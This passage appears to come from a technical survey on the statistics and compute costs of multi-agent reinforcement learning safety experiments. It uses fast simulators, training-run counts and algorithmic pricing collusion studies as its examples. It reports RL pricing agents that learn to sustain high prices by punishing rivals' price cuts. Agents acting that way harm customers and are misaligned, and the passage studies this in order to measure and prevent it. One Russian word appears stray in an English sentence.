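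| Particle task | Original simulator and older libraries | 480 | 14 |
| StarCraft battles | StarCraft II with PyMARL | 7,000–32,500 | up to 31 |
| Coins | Melting Pot | 280 | 50 or 430 |
| Stock exchange, ten agents of each type | The authors' CPU version | 360–420 | 200–240 |
| Assistive robot | Assistive Gym | 139–412 | 25 |
| Electricity balancing market | General-purpose solvers; Stable-Baselines3 | 9–71 | 3.8 |
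| Pokémon battles | Pokémon Showdown | 23,000 | 22,000 |

The StarCraft row has the widest gap. Rutherford and colleagues' PPO settings for SMAX use 64 parallel copies, compared with 10,000 in their throughput test. A run of 10 million steps took about ten minutes, or roughly 17,000 steps per second, which is less than 1% of the speed the small battle reached with random actions. A researcher can't close the gap simply by adding copies, because that also changes how the agents learn.

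Coins, a game in which each of two players can take the other's coins, has two training speedups because Guo and colleagues tried two older training libraries. A billion steps took about 3 hours in *SocialJax*. In the older simulator, Melting Pot, they took around 150 hours with the RLlib library and 1,300 with Stable-Baselines3, so the choice of library alone changed the speedup almost ninefold. The Pokémon speedup stays very large in training for a similar reason. Messages between programs slowed the original server from 21,000 steps per second with random actions to 681 in training.

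The *Assistax* training figure is the least certain in the table. Hinckeldey and colleagues estimated that a run of 40 million steps takes roughly 20 minutes, against 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym. They extrapolated from 5 timed training updates to the full 610, which is reasonable for a program that does the same work in every update. They call the comparison "indicative rather than controlled", since the two systems also differ in how they spread the work.

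Off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which reuse old experience, gain less from parallel simulation than PPO does. In Rutherford and colleagues' tests, Q-learning took 60 minutes per run on SMAX where PPO took 10, and 10 minutes on the cooking game Overcooked where PPO took 1. Q-learning works best with a certain balance between collecting new steps and relearning from old ones, and running thousands of copies of the simulation produces too many new steps. Researchers can restore the balance with more updates, which take time, or with fewer copies, as Rutherford and colleagues did, which reduces throughput.

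The choice of learning algorithm can matter more to an experiment than the headline speedup. The StarCraft comparison of 560 runs would have taken five months of simulation on a CPU. At SMAX speeds, 560 PPO runs take 93 GPU-hours, even though each is five times as long as the runs in the original estimate. If half of them use Q-learning instead, the total rises to 327 GPU-hours, including 280 for Q-learning.

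### A cost formula and Amdahl's law

The cost of an experiment on one accelerator is approximately

GPU-hours = R × (S/θ + L) / 3,600

where R is the number of training runs, S the number of environment steps per run, θ the throughput in steps per second, and L the seconds each run spends on learning. When many small runs share the chip, θ is their combined throughput and L is the learning time divided among them. A faster simulator raises θ and leaves L alone. The safety researcher usually wants to raise R, since even the comparison of average scores in *CRAX* needed more than three seeds.

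How much a faster simulator helps depends on how much of the time simulation took in the first place. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, makes this exact. If simulation takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

According to Karten and colleagues, simulation typically takes 50 to 90% of training time. If only the simulation gets faster, training can speed up by at most a factor of 2 when simulation takes 50% of the time, and by at most 10 when it takes 90%. The factors of 14, 31 and 50 in the table can exceed these limits because compiling everything into one program also speeds up other parts of training, as it did for Pong.

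Larger networks lower p, the share of run time spent on simulation. If a run spends 90 seconds on simulation and 10 on learning, a simulator that is 1,000 times faster cuts the total from 100 seconds to about 10. If the agents' network takes ten times as long to train, the same simulator cuts the run from 190 seconds to about 100, a speedup of 1.9 times. With a network that takes a hundred times as long, the speedup is about 1.09 times. Karten and colleagues measured a 4% share for their largest networks, so a faster simulator could cut the run time by at most 4%.

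The same effect appears on a smaller scale in Generals.io. Straka and colleagues' simulator could run 42.8 million steps per second, but training a 15-million-parameter network still took seven days on four GPUs. Updating the network on only the most informative part of the experience halved the time per training update, which suggests that learning took more time than simulation. The resulting agent beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

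In *Assistax*, by contrast, simulating 40 million steps at the measured speed would take 84 to 89% of the estimated training time in the four tasks with figures for both. Contact between bodies takes a lot of computation and the networks are small, so a faster physics engine would still shorten these runs considerably.

### A budget for a thousand runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know in what share of training runs the washing robot learns to press too hard on the person's arm, and decides on 1,000 runs of 40 million steps each. The simulator runs this task at about 39,900 steps per second, so simulation takes 1,001 seconds per run. Hinckeldey and colleagues estimate that a complete run takes 1,128 seconds, which leaves 127 seconds for learning.

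1,000 × (1,001 + 127) / 3,600 ≈ 313 GPU-hours

The runs would take 13 days on one GPU, or under two days on eight. The same number of runs in Assistive Gym, at 8.3 hours each, would occupy one machine for 346 days. Doubling the simulator's speed would cut the total to 174 GPU-hours. If the agents instead needed networks that took ten times as long to train, the total at the original simulator speed would be 631 GPU-hours, and doubling that speed would save only 22%.

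A comparison with ten runs takes about three hours in the new simulator. It would have taken three and a half days in the older one, which was already feasible. A thousand runs would have been much harder for a group with one or two machines. Hinckeldey and colleagues' tuning of their algorithms gives some idea of what such a group can now attempt. They tried 168 combinations of settings with 12 seeds each, or 2,016 runs for every pairing of an algorithm with a task. At 8.3 hours per run in the older simulator, a single pairing would have taken almost two years on one machine. However, they used the extra runs to find good settings, and twelve seeds per setting is still few for estimating how often something goes wrong.

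The Generals.io agent cost 672 GPU-hours for one run. A thousand such runs would keep a single GPU busy for 77 years.

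## How many training runs a safety claim needs

A thousand training runs of the washing robot would take 313 GPU-hours, but the number of runs a researcher needs depends on the claim. Ten may be enough to show that one method scores higher than another on average. It takes about three thousand to show that training produces a harmful group less than once in a thousand runs.

### One trained group is one observation

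A million episodes from one trained pair of sellers count as only one observation when estimating how often training leads to collusion. A formula for the variance quantifies this.

If a researcher trains R groups and tests each in E episodes, the variance of the average outcome is

σ²(runs) / R + σ²(episodes) / (R × E)

σ²(runs) measures how much the trained groups differ from one another, and σ²(episodes) measures how much one group's results vary from episode to episode. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If half of all runs end in collusion (scored 1) and half in competition (scored 0), σ²(runs) is 0.25. With one run, the standard error is 0.5 regardless of the number of episodes, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 runs.

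*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how a single run can mislead. It compared two reward objectives, with three seeds each, on a measure of behavioural dependence. Every run gave a statistically significant result, but for one objective the effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who ran only one seed for that objective could have reported a significant effect in either direction, depending on the seed.

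Too few episodes can also mislead researchers by making similar training runs look different. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then ran every trained policy for 100 episodes. In one case all ten seeds had a similar spread of scores, so a researcher who ran only a few episodes per seed could have mistaken ordinary variation between episodes for a difference between seeds. An experiment on prevalence needs enough episodes to classify each group correctly, and any remaining budget is better spent on more runs.

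Even the seed isn't quite the right thing to count, because two runs with the same seed can end differently. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that fixing the seed may not remove all randomness, since GPU calculations are not always repeatable.

### What an average can hide

On the game Q\*bert, one of the algorithms that Clary and colleagues tested averaged 2,425 points, which was among its least common scores. Its scores formed two clusters, one on either side of the average, and a single trained policy could score in both. In Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all ten seeds. In a safety experiment, the first pattern would mean that a trained group misbehaves some of the time, so testing it for longer would reveal the problem. The second would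 mean that some groups misbehave and others don't, which only more training runs would reveal.

Economists also often report collusion as an average, using a *collusion index* on which 0 is competition and 1 is a joint monopoly. An average index of 0.4 could mean that every pair of sellers charges somewhat more than the competitive price, or that 40% of pairs charge the monopoly price while the rest compete. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) therefore plots all 100 runs as well as their average. The average was about 0.3, but individual runs ranged from 0.1 to 0.6.

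Multi-agent training is especially prone to such splits because many games have several stable outcomes. If everyone drives on the same side of the road, no driver gains by switching, whichever side that is. Chance can decide which outcome a run settles on, as it did with the two sellers' prices. *PopGen* (2026) trained five sets of four policies on a task with four possible meeting points, using a different seed for each policy. Only one set covered all four meeting points, and in another set all four policies chose the western one.

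*PopGen* attributes this to self-play, which has no mechanism to make seeds differ from one another. But part of the explanation is that four seeds is a small sample. Even if all four meeting points were equally likely, four seeds would cover them all only 9% of the time. A 95% chance of covering them all would take 16 seeds.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

Training runs that settled on different conventions can look equally good when agents play only with their training partners. Researchers detect the difference with *cross-play*, in which they freeze the trained policies and pair agents from separate runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) used cross-play to sort a population into clusters of policies that worked well with each other and badly with the rest.

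Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents. Agents in their original pairs had an average price-based collusion index of 0.67. In 2,000 random matchings of agents from different runs, the average fell to 0.13. Here too the average was a poor summary, because when the researchers followed prices over time, some were at the lowest level allowed and others were scattered above it.

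A poor cross-play score can mean that the agents learned different conventions, or that a new partner leads them into situations they never met in training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether price disagreement was the cause by matching agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price. These agents did just as badly together, with an index of 0.138, so disagreement about the price can't have been the main cause. *OvercookedV2* (2025) trained two populations of ten agents in a cooking game. Agents in the second population still trained only with themselves, but they began each episode from situations recorded while mismatched agents played together. If a cross-play gap remains after this training, different conventions become the more likely explanation.

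Separate runs don't always diverge. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trained driving agents with five seeds and found that they did about as well with partners from other runs as with partners from their own run. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested whether agents from different seeds of one program are a fair substitute for agents from different developers, using 176 policies trained with 22 variants of the training software. Among the eleven variants whose agents played well enough to analyse, agents coordinated as well with partners from other variants as with partners from their own.

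Cross-play produces many numbers from few runs, which can make a study look larger than it is. Ten runs give 45 pairs of different agents but only ten independent results. A few bad runs can also dominate the average. If three of eight policies are faulty, 18 of the 28 possible pairs contain at least one of them, and the method as a whole can appear to produce incompatible agents.

Dropping the eleven weak variants made sense in a test of coordination. In a prevalence estimate, however, leaving out failed runs changes "40% of runs" to "40% of the runs we kept". Frick mainly analyses cases in which a price cut was unprofitable, and warns that treating them as typical would overstate how reliably agents learn to collude. Researchers should decide which runs count before they see the results.

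### Seeing a behaviour at least once

If a behaviour has prevalence p, a single run lacks it with probability 1 − p, and R independent runs all lack it with probability (1 − p)^R. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, that probability can be no more than 0.05:

(1 − p)^R ≤ 0.05, which gives R ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a prevalence of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the researcher needs 299 runs. On the particle task, 299 runs would take 14.5 days on one machine at PyMARL's 70 minutes per run, or 58 seconds at the rate Rutherford and colleagues reached with 1,024 runs at once. A batch of only 299 would take longer than 58 seconds, because even a single run took 130 seconds. Training all 1,024 would make more sense, because it gives a 95% chance of catching a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.3%.

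The formula also gives how common a behaviour must be for a given number of runs to reveal it. Three runs have a 95% chance of showing a behaviour only if at least 63% of runs produce it. That threshold falls to 45% with five runs, 26% with ten, and 14% with twenty. The handful of seeds customary in this field is enough to show what training usually does, but will often miss a harmful outcome that occurs in one run out of ten.

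### When no run shows the behaviour

A researcher who finds no harmful group can't conclude that the prevalence is zero, but can put an upper limit on it. The limit is the prevalence at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, so it solves (1 − p)^R = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. This gives the *rule of three*:

upper limit on p ≈ 3 / R

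After 100 clean runs, the prevalence is probably below 3%, and after 1,024 it is probably below 0.3%. The approximation is rough when there are few runs. With ten clean runs, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. With one clean run, the exact limit is 95%, however many episodes the researcher tests.

The same reasoning applies when every run shows the behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under a stricter stopping rule, to check that their shorter training hadn't caused their results. In all five, the rival answered a forced price cut by lowering its own price, and prices then recovered. This result only rules out a prevalence below 55%. The researchers would like to see larger populations trained this way.

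The rule of three assumes that the researcher recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the test catches only half of the harmful groups, the limit doubles to 6 / R. For subtle behaviours such as collusion, missed cases can cause more error than too few runs. The limit also applies only to the algorithm, settings and environment that the researcher used, so a thousand clean runs with one learning rate can't rule out the behaviour at another.

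### Telling two prevalences apart

Most safety research asks whether a change makes a bad outcome more or less common. This takes more runs than seeing the outcome once, because chance affects both of the numbers in the comparison. The usual approximation for the runs per condition is

R = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference.

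In Frick's experiment, price cuts didn't pay in 36% of the tested cases. Suppose a new training method lowered such a figure to 26%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.2304 + 0.1924) / 0.01, or about 330 runs per condition. It divides by the square of the difference, so telling 36% from 31% takes about 1,400 runs per condition.

The following table converts these claims into time, with the two speeds for the particle task.

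| Aim | Total runs | One at a time, 70 minutes each | At JaxMARL's rate for 1,024 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a 10% behaviour at least once | 29 | 1.4 days | 6 seconds |
| See a 1% behaviour at least once | 299 | 14.5 days | 58 seconds |
| Estimate a prevalence of 36% to within 5 points | 355 | 17 days | 69 seconds |
| Tell 36% from 26% | 664 | 32 days | 2 minutes |
| Tell 36% from 31% | 2,800 | 136 days | 9 minutes |
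| See a 0.1% behaviour at least once | 2,995 | 146 days | 10 minutes |

With the older software, a patient researcher could have managed the first four on one machine, and a laboratory with many machines could have managed them all. Faster simulation cuts the time lost to a mistake in the set-up from a month to a few minutes, at least for agents as simple as these.

Published experiments often have far fewer runs than the table suggests they need. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) trained 100 pairs of sellers for each of two algorithms, a large number for this field. When they varied settings such as the learning rate, they trained 40 pairs for each value. With 100 runs per condition, an experiment has a 34% chance of detecting a fall in prevalence from 36% to 26%. With 40, the chance is 16%, and prevalence would have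 to fall to about 11% to be detected reliably.

Friedrich and colleagues compared values of the collusion index, which contain more information than a yes or no for each run, so fewer runs can be enough. The calculation applies to estimates of the share of markets in which sellers collude. Friedrich and colleagues report that one run takes less than an hour on a laptop, so even 664 runs would take at most four weeks on that laptop.

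### The twenty-seed study in *CRAX*

*CRAX*, the safe-learning benchmark from June 2026, provides the best evidence on how many seeds a fast simulator makes practical, though it covers only single agents. A simulated robot earns reward for a task such as reaching a goal or walking forward, and incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, exceeds a speed limit or breaks some other rule. The benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The evaluation compared ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, with seven methods that account for it. Each run lasted 500 million steps.

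*CRAX* runs on the GPU, while the main alternative, Safety-Gymnasium, runs on the CPU. On three tasks that exist in both, with identical hardware, Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few parallel environments, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 environments. *CRAX* kept speeding up with thousands of environments and peaked at 340,000 steps per second on one task and around a million on the other two, 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak.

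The full evaluation takes 1,920 runs, covering eight methods, eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds. *CRAX* completes it in two weeks on a single H100 GPU, and the paper estimates that Safety-Gymnasium would need close to a year. This speedup of about 26 times is near the bottom of the range for raw speed.

For the seed study, the researchers trained all eight methods on the easiest level of every task with 20 seeds each, 1,280 runs in total. They then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would have been with fewer seeds. As mentioned earlier, half the interval's width averaged about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slowly after that. On the most erratic task, in which a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground, half the width was 382% of the average score with two seeds.

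On two tasks, reaching a target with a robot arm and pushing a block to a goal, three runs gave a narrower interval than twenty. In both, the first three runs agreed by chance, as the next seventeen showed. This is worse than a wide interval, because a researcher with only the first three results would have had no sign of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues had found the same weakness on 26 Atari games, where a standard method gave intervals that were too narrow with three runs.

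*CRAX* concludes that adding seeds beyond five helps little on most tasks, and its own main results use ten. Those numbers are reasonable for comparing average scores when the differences are large. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each, drew smaller samples from the results, and found that measuring median scores precisely took 50 to 100 runs. Detecting an artificial 25% increase in one set of scores took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% increase took 100. They recommend averaging only the middle half of the scores, which needs fewer runs.

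Neither answer applies to estimating how common a behaviour is across training runs. If a behaviour appears in 10% of runs, an experiment with five runs has a 59% chance of missing it. Each extra seed is another chance to see a rare outcome, even when it would barely change the average. There is a hint of this in *CRAX*, where the interval on the hardest tasks was still about 30% with twenty seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. If that happened in two of the twenty runs, the true share of failed runs could be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

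The benchmark's definition of safety raises a similar problem. *CRAX* counts a method as safe on a task when its cost, averaged over seeds, stays below 25 per episode. A method with nine runs at a cost of 20 and one at 60 would average 24 and pass, even though one run's cost was more than twice the limit. The method PPOLag passed the first level of a navigation task with an average of 24.9, so it is quite possible that almost half of its runs exceeded the limit.

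More runs are feasible in this simulator. A PPO run on the robot-arm task took 13 minutes, so 299 runs would take about 65 hours on the same GPU. The same number of runs on a Safety-Gymnasium task at 20,000 steps per second would take 86 days. Repeating the 299 runs for every method and task would still take months, so a researcher would have to pick the few combinations where a rare failure matters most.

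### Reusing seeds across conditions

When researchers compare two conditions, they can sometimes save runs by using the same seeds in both. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out when this helps. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes with and without some change. If the researcher trains both versions on each of n seeds and averages the differences, the variance of the result is

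[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / n

The covariance term is zero when the two conditions use different seeds, so pairing helps when a seed that gives a high outcome in one condition tends to do so in the other. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is ρ, a paired experiment estimates the difference as precisely as an unpaired one with 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs, which is ten times as many when ρ is 0.9.

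Sharma tested this in a simulated economy where a government and 100 households all learn. He trained the government with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for each, or 44 runs in total. When the government's goal combined output and equality, the option lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Comparing runs in pairs that shared a seed gave an interval for the change of −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same runs as if they were independent, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, so he couldn't have ruled out zero effect. Without pairing, he would have needed about 21 times as many runs to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

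According to Sharma, the seed largely decides which of a few tax regimes the government settles on, and the basic income then shifts the result only slightly. Pairing may help less in a safety experiment, because an intervention against collusion is supposed to change which outcome the agents reach. If same-seed results are uncorrelated across the two conditions, pairing makes no difference to the variance, and if they are negatively correlated, it makes the estimate less precise. Sharma also notes that the seed has to control the same things in both conditions. JAX's explicit random keys make this easier, because the researcher can give both conditions the same starting policies and the same random events. *TANDEM* tested its methods on the same 100 worlds, which removes the variation due to easy or hard worlds but not the chance variation between training runs.

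For yes-or-no outcomes, the saving from pairing is limited. Pairing saves the most when every seed that leads to collusion under the new method also does so under the old one. In the comparison of 36% with 26%, the researcher would then need around 70 seeds per condition instead of 330. With a correlation of 0.5, they would need about 170. Pairing can't reduce the 299 runs needed to see a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs once, because that test has no second condition.

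## Whether pricing agents learn to collude

Pricing is one of the few multi-agent safety problems that researchers have studied with hundreds or thousands of independent training runs. Most of these researchers use the same small market, for which they can calculate the competitive and monopoly outcomes exactly. Their estimates of how often agents collude still differ, partly because they use different algorithms and partly because they define collusion differently.

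### The repeated pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products to the same customers. In every round both post a price at the same moment, having seen each other's price from the round before. Under *logit demand*, the share of customers who buy from seller A is

q = e^((a − p)/μ) / (e^((a − p)/μ) + e^((a − p′)/μ) + 1)

where p is A's price, p′ is B's price and a is the quality of the products. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. The number μ measures how different the two products seem to customers, so a small μ makes them switch readily to the cheaper one. Unlike in the earlier two-seller market, the cheaper seller doesn't take every customer. A's profit per potential customer is (p − c) × q, where c is the cost of one unit.

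Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set a = 2, μ = 0.25 and c = 1, and many later studies kept these values. With 1,000 potential customers, they give:

| Prices | A's customers | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 471 | 223 | 223 |
| Both charge 1.65 | 445 | 289 | 289 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 365 | 337 | 337 |
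| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.925 | 624 | 412 | 200 |

The *competitive price* is 1.473, because neither seller can then earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The *monopoly price* of 1.925 gives the highest combined profit. The collusion index places the sellers' average profit between the two:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

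Two sellers who both charge 1.65 score (289 − 223) / (337 − 223) = 0.58, although their price is only 39% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Some studies calculate an index from prices instead, so their figures cannot be compared with those based on profits.

The last row of the table shows why high prices are hard to maintain. If B charges 1.925, A's best price for that round is about 1.66, which earns it 75 more than matching B. If both sellers then charge the competitive price for one round before returning to 1.925, A loses 114 in that round, or 108 after applying a discount factor of 0.95. The loss is larger than the gain, so A does better by not undercutting B. If B didn't respond, A would gain 75 every time it undercut B, and keeping A's price at 1.925 would be a mistake.

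### The forced-deviation test

A high index alone doesn't show that sellers are colluding. Two sellers who picked prices at random, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, would score about 0.5. Economists therefore usually speak of collusion only when rewards and punishments hold the high prices up. To look for punishment, researchers use a *forced-deviation test*:

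1. They stop the learning and switch off random exploration, so that both policies are fixed.
2. They let the sellers trade until prices settle.
3. They override one seller's choice for a single round and make it cut its price, often to whatever earns most against the rival's last price.
4. They hand control back to the policy and record both prices over the following rounds.
5. They compare the seller's total profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

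If the rival responds to a price cut by lowering its own price, and the seller that cut first ends up worse off, punishment is keeping prices high. If the rival does nothing and the cut raises the seller's profit, the agents have merely failed to discover a profitable move. In intermediate cases, the rival reacts but too weakly to make the cut unprofitable.

A price drop after the cut can still be mistaken for punishment, because some agents respond to any unexpected price by lowering their own. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) therefore tested Q-learning agents with forced price rises as well as cuts, and reports a slightly different response to the rises. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) cites Epivent and Lambin's finding that standard Q-learning agents punish price rises as well as cuts. Colluding sellers have no obvious reason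 to punish a rival for charging more, so part of the apparent punishment may be a general reaction to unexpected prices.

Banerjee trained 100 pairs of deep Q-learning agents that did respond differently to rises and cuts in a rival's price. When the rival's price rose by 0.157 for five rounds, the other agent raised its own by about 0.099. When the rival's price fell by the same amount, the agent cut its own by about 0.057. This difference is expected under collusion. But these agents could only choose among six moves defined relative to the rival's price, such as undercutting it, matching it or following it upward, which made the pattern easier to learn.

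### Q-learning and the exploration objection

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning with a lookup table and let each seller choose among 15 prices. The table has 3,375 values, one for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 situations the previous round can produce. Each round updates only one value, so learning is slow. A run ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. At the midpoint of the settings they tried, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

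The index ended between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast the agents learned and how long they explored. In the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, both sellers played best responses to each other in about half of 1,000 runs. In the other half they came close, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2% of profit. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time and prices gradually recovered.

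They also trained agents in conditions where collusion shouldn't work. With the profits in the table above, even permanent punishment can't deter a price cut if the discount rate is below about 0.4. At a discount rate of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Agents with no memory of past prices can't punish price cuts, and they also ended near the competitive level. The price grid doesn't contain the exact competitive price, which could account for up to 0.12 of these scores. Contrary to the theory, the index rose slightly again at even lower discount rates. Calvano and colleagues think this is because the discount rate also affects how fast the agents learn.

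Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that agents can appear to collude because they explored badly. In the market with prices of 2, 3 and 4, for example, suppose A tries a price of 3 only a few times early on, and B happens to be charging 2 each time. A earns nothing and records 3 as a bad price. As exploration fades, A settles on 4 and never tries 3 again, although it would now earn 30 instead of 20 by doing so. If B gets stuck in the same way, both charge the monopoly price, but neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

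There is evidence that learning agents can reach high prices without colluding. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, short-sighted agents with no memory restricted output even more than agents that were able to punish. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes work in which Q-learning agents that explored enough didn't collude. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) reports that learning agents sometimes reach high prices in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

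The objection doesn't refute the 2020 result, because removing the agents' memory lowered prices and many pairs were playing best responses. But it does mean that a high index is weak evidence of collusion in any experiment without a forced-deviation test or a comparable control.

Customers pay the same high prices whether the agents set them by mistake or sustain them by punishing undercutting, but the remedies differ. One seller with better software can discover that undercutting pays if the prices are a mistake, but not if punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. Abada and Lambin, who studied agents trading battery storage, found that a regulator may be able to prevent the high prices by intervening while the agents learn.

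### A market with limited stock and a deadline

Friedrich and colleagues built a market in JAX where sellers, like airlines and hotels, have a fixed stock to sell before a deadline. An episode lasts 20 rounds with 1,000 potential customers in each, and each seller starts with 8,800 units, enough to sell 440 per round. Undercutting is less attractive than in the standard game because a seller can run out of stock before serving all the customers it attracts. This raises the competitive price from about 1.47 to 1.693, while the monopoly price stays at 1.925.

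In theory, sellers in this market shouldn't collude. Nobody can punish a price cut in round 20, the last round, so both sellers should compete then. Since round 20 will be competitive whatever happens, nobody can use it to punish a cut in round 19 either, and the same argument applies all the way back to round 1. But the agents learn by trial and error and may never discover this reasoning.

Over the last tenth of training, the average index was 0.43 for 100 pairs of PPO agents and 0.23 for 100 pairs of deep Q-learning agents. In the runs that Friedrich and colleagues plot, prices fell to the competitive level while the agents were still acting largely at random, then rose together as the agents became more predictable. This index penalises unequal outcomes, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 0.70 to 0.90 from 2020. For example, if one seller scores 0 and the other 0.2, the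 ordinary average is 0.1, but the index is 0.05.

The deep Q-learning agents raised their prices during an episode and then cut them near the end, so they had learned the last step of the theoretical argument but not the rest. When Friedrich and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price in round 1 or round 9, the rival reacted only slightly, and both soon returned to their usual prices. This very mild punishment was just enough to cancel the gain from cutting. The seller that cut broke even over the episode, and its rival lost about 0.2% of its profit.

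Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the agents rely on rewards and punishments, because at every stage of the episode the agents preferred to answer a rival's price cut with a lower price. But they averaged these replies over 100 pairs, and Frick points out that no agent follows such an average policy. The PPO agents punished even less. They started with high prices, gradually undercut each other and returned to the high level by the end. PPO thus had the higher index but the weaker punishments, which is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of how firmly agents collude.

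Friedrich and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Collusion increased with longer episodes, as one would expect if agents need time to punish, and decreased with tighter stock limits. Hiding the round number lowered the index from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for deep Q-learning. This drop is a little surprising because an unknown deadline should make collusion easier to sustain, though the agents could still estimate the time from their remaining stock. Training PPO on a very large number of parallel episodes made the agents compete throughout, so the usual way of speeding up training can remove the behaviour under study.

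### What the 36% in Frick's experiment counts

If prices change once an hour, as they do on average at German petrol stations, the 850,000 rounds in the 2020 experiment would take 97 years. A regulator could reasonably ignore a danger that takes so long to appear. Frick therefore tested whether a newer algorithm would learn to collude sooner in the same market.

The algorithm, *soft actor-critic*, trains one network to estimate the value of actions and another to choose them, and keeps the choices partly random so that the agent continues to explore. It can set any price within a range, and what it learns about a price of 1.70 also changes its estimate for 1.71, whereas a lookup table treats the two as unrelated. Within 50,000 rounds, or just under six years of hourly prices, some pairs had learned to sustain high prices by punishing price cuts. That is still slow, but no longer far from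 the couple of years that collusion seems to have taken to develop in the German market.

It is less clear how many pairs learned this. Frick's abstract says that learned punishments make a one-round price cut unprofitable "in 36% of simulations". The introduction instead gives 36% as the share of tested deviations that were unprofitable, and the results table supports the introduction. Frick trained 100 pairs and tested each seller separately, so the cut was unprofitable in about 72 of 200 tests.

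High prices are stable only if neither seller in a pair gains by cutting its price. The share of stable pairs could be anywhere from 0, if the 72 passes came from different pairs, to 36%, if they came from 36 pairs in which both sellers passed. The abstract would be right in the второй case. The reported confidence interval of 30% to 43% was also calculated as if the 200 tests were independent, so it is probably too narrow if partners tend to pass or fail together.

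Passing the test doesn't mean prices are high, either. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were close to the competitive level, 41% of cuts were unprofitable because undercutting gains little at such prices. The share then fell to 29% at 30,000 rounds and rose to 36% at 50,000. Runs that passed the test tended to have higher profits, but the correlation was only 0.20.

Many of the failures were narrow. The median gain from a cut was 0.0029% of profit over 100 rounds, or about 0.3% of a single round's profit. A slightly harsher punishment would have made a cut unprofitable for many sellers, so the 36% figure depends heavily on small differences.

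The evidence that some agents learn real punishment is much better. In the cases that passed, the rival cut its price for one round, and the two sellers then raised their prices again by matching each other and adding a little each time. When Frick repeated the forced cut for five rounds, 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained unprofitable. In one run the paper examines closely, the sellers gradually returned to high prices after a small cut, but after a large one they settled at a second resting point near the competitive price.

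With three sellers, the average index fell from about 0.30 to 0.25, and the share of unprofitable cuts from 36% to 30%. With four, punishment took around 100,000 rounds to make a sizeable share of cuts unprofitable. Estimating how common collusion is among two sellers would require counting the pairs in which both sellers pass and prices are well above the competitive level. The 100 existing runs contain the data for this.

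### The algorithm and the market change the answer

*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) compared several algorithms in three markets, with 50 runs for every combination. In the standard market, the cheaper seller takes all the customers. The second market is the same, except that each seller can serve at most 60% of potential demand. The third has logit demand. The table shows the percentage of runs classified as collusive, then the percentage classified as competitive. In the remaining runs, the sellers settled on clearly different prices.

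| Algorithm | Standard market | Limited capacity | Logit demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 68 / 0 | 94 / 0 | 52 / 0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 36 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 62 / 38 |
| PPO, any price | 54 / 46 | 100 / 0 | 24 / 76 |
| PPO, 15 prices | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 60 / 40 |
| Soft actor-critic | 84 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 80 / 12 |

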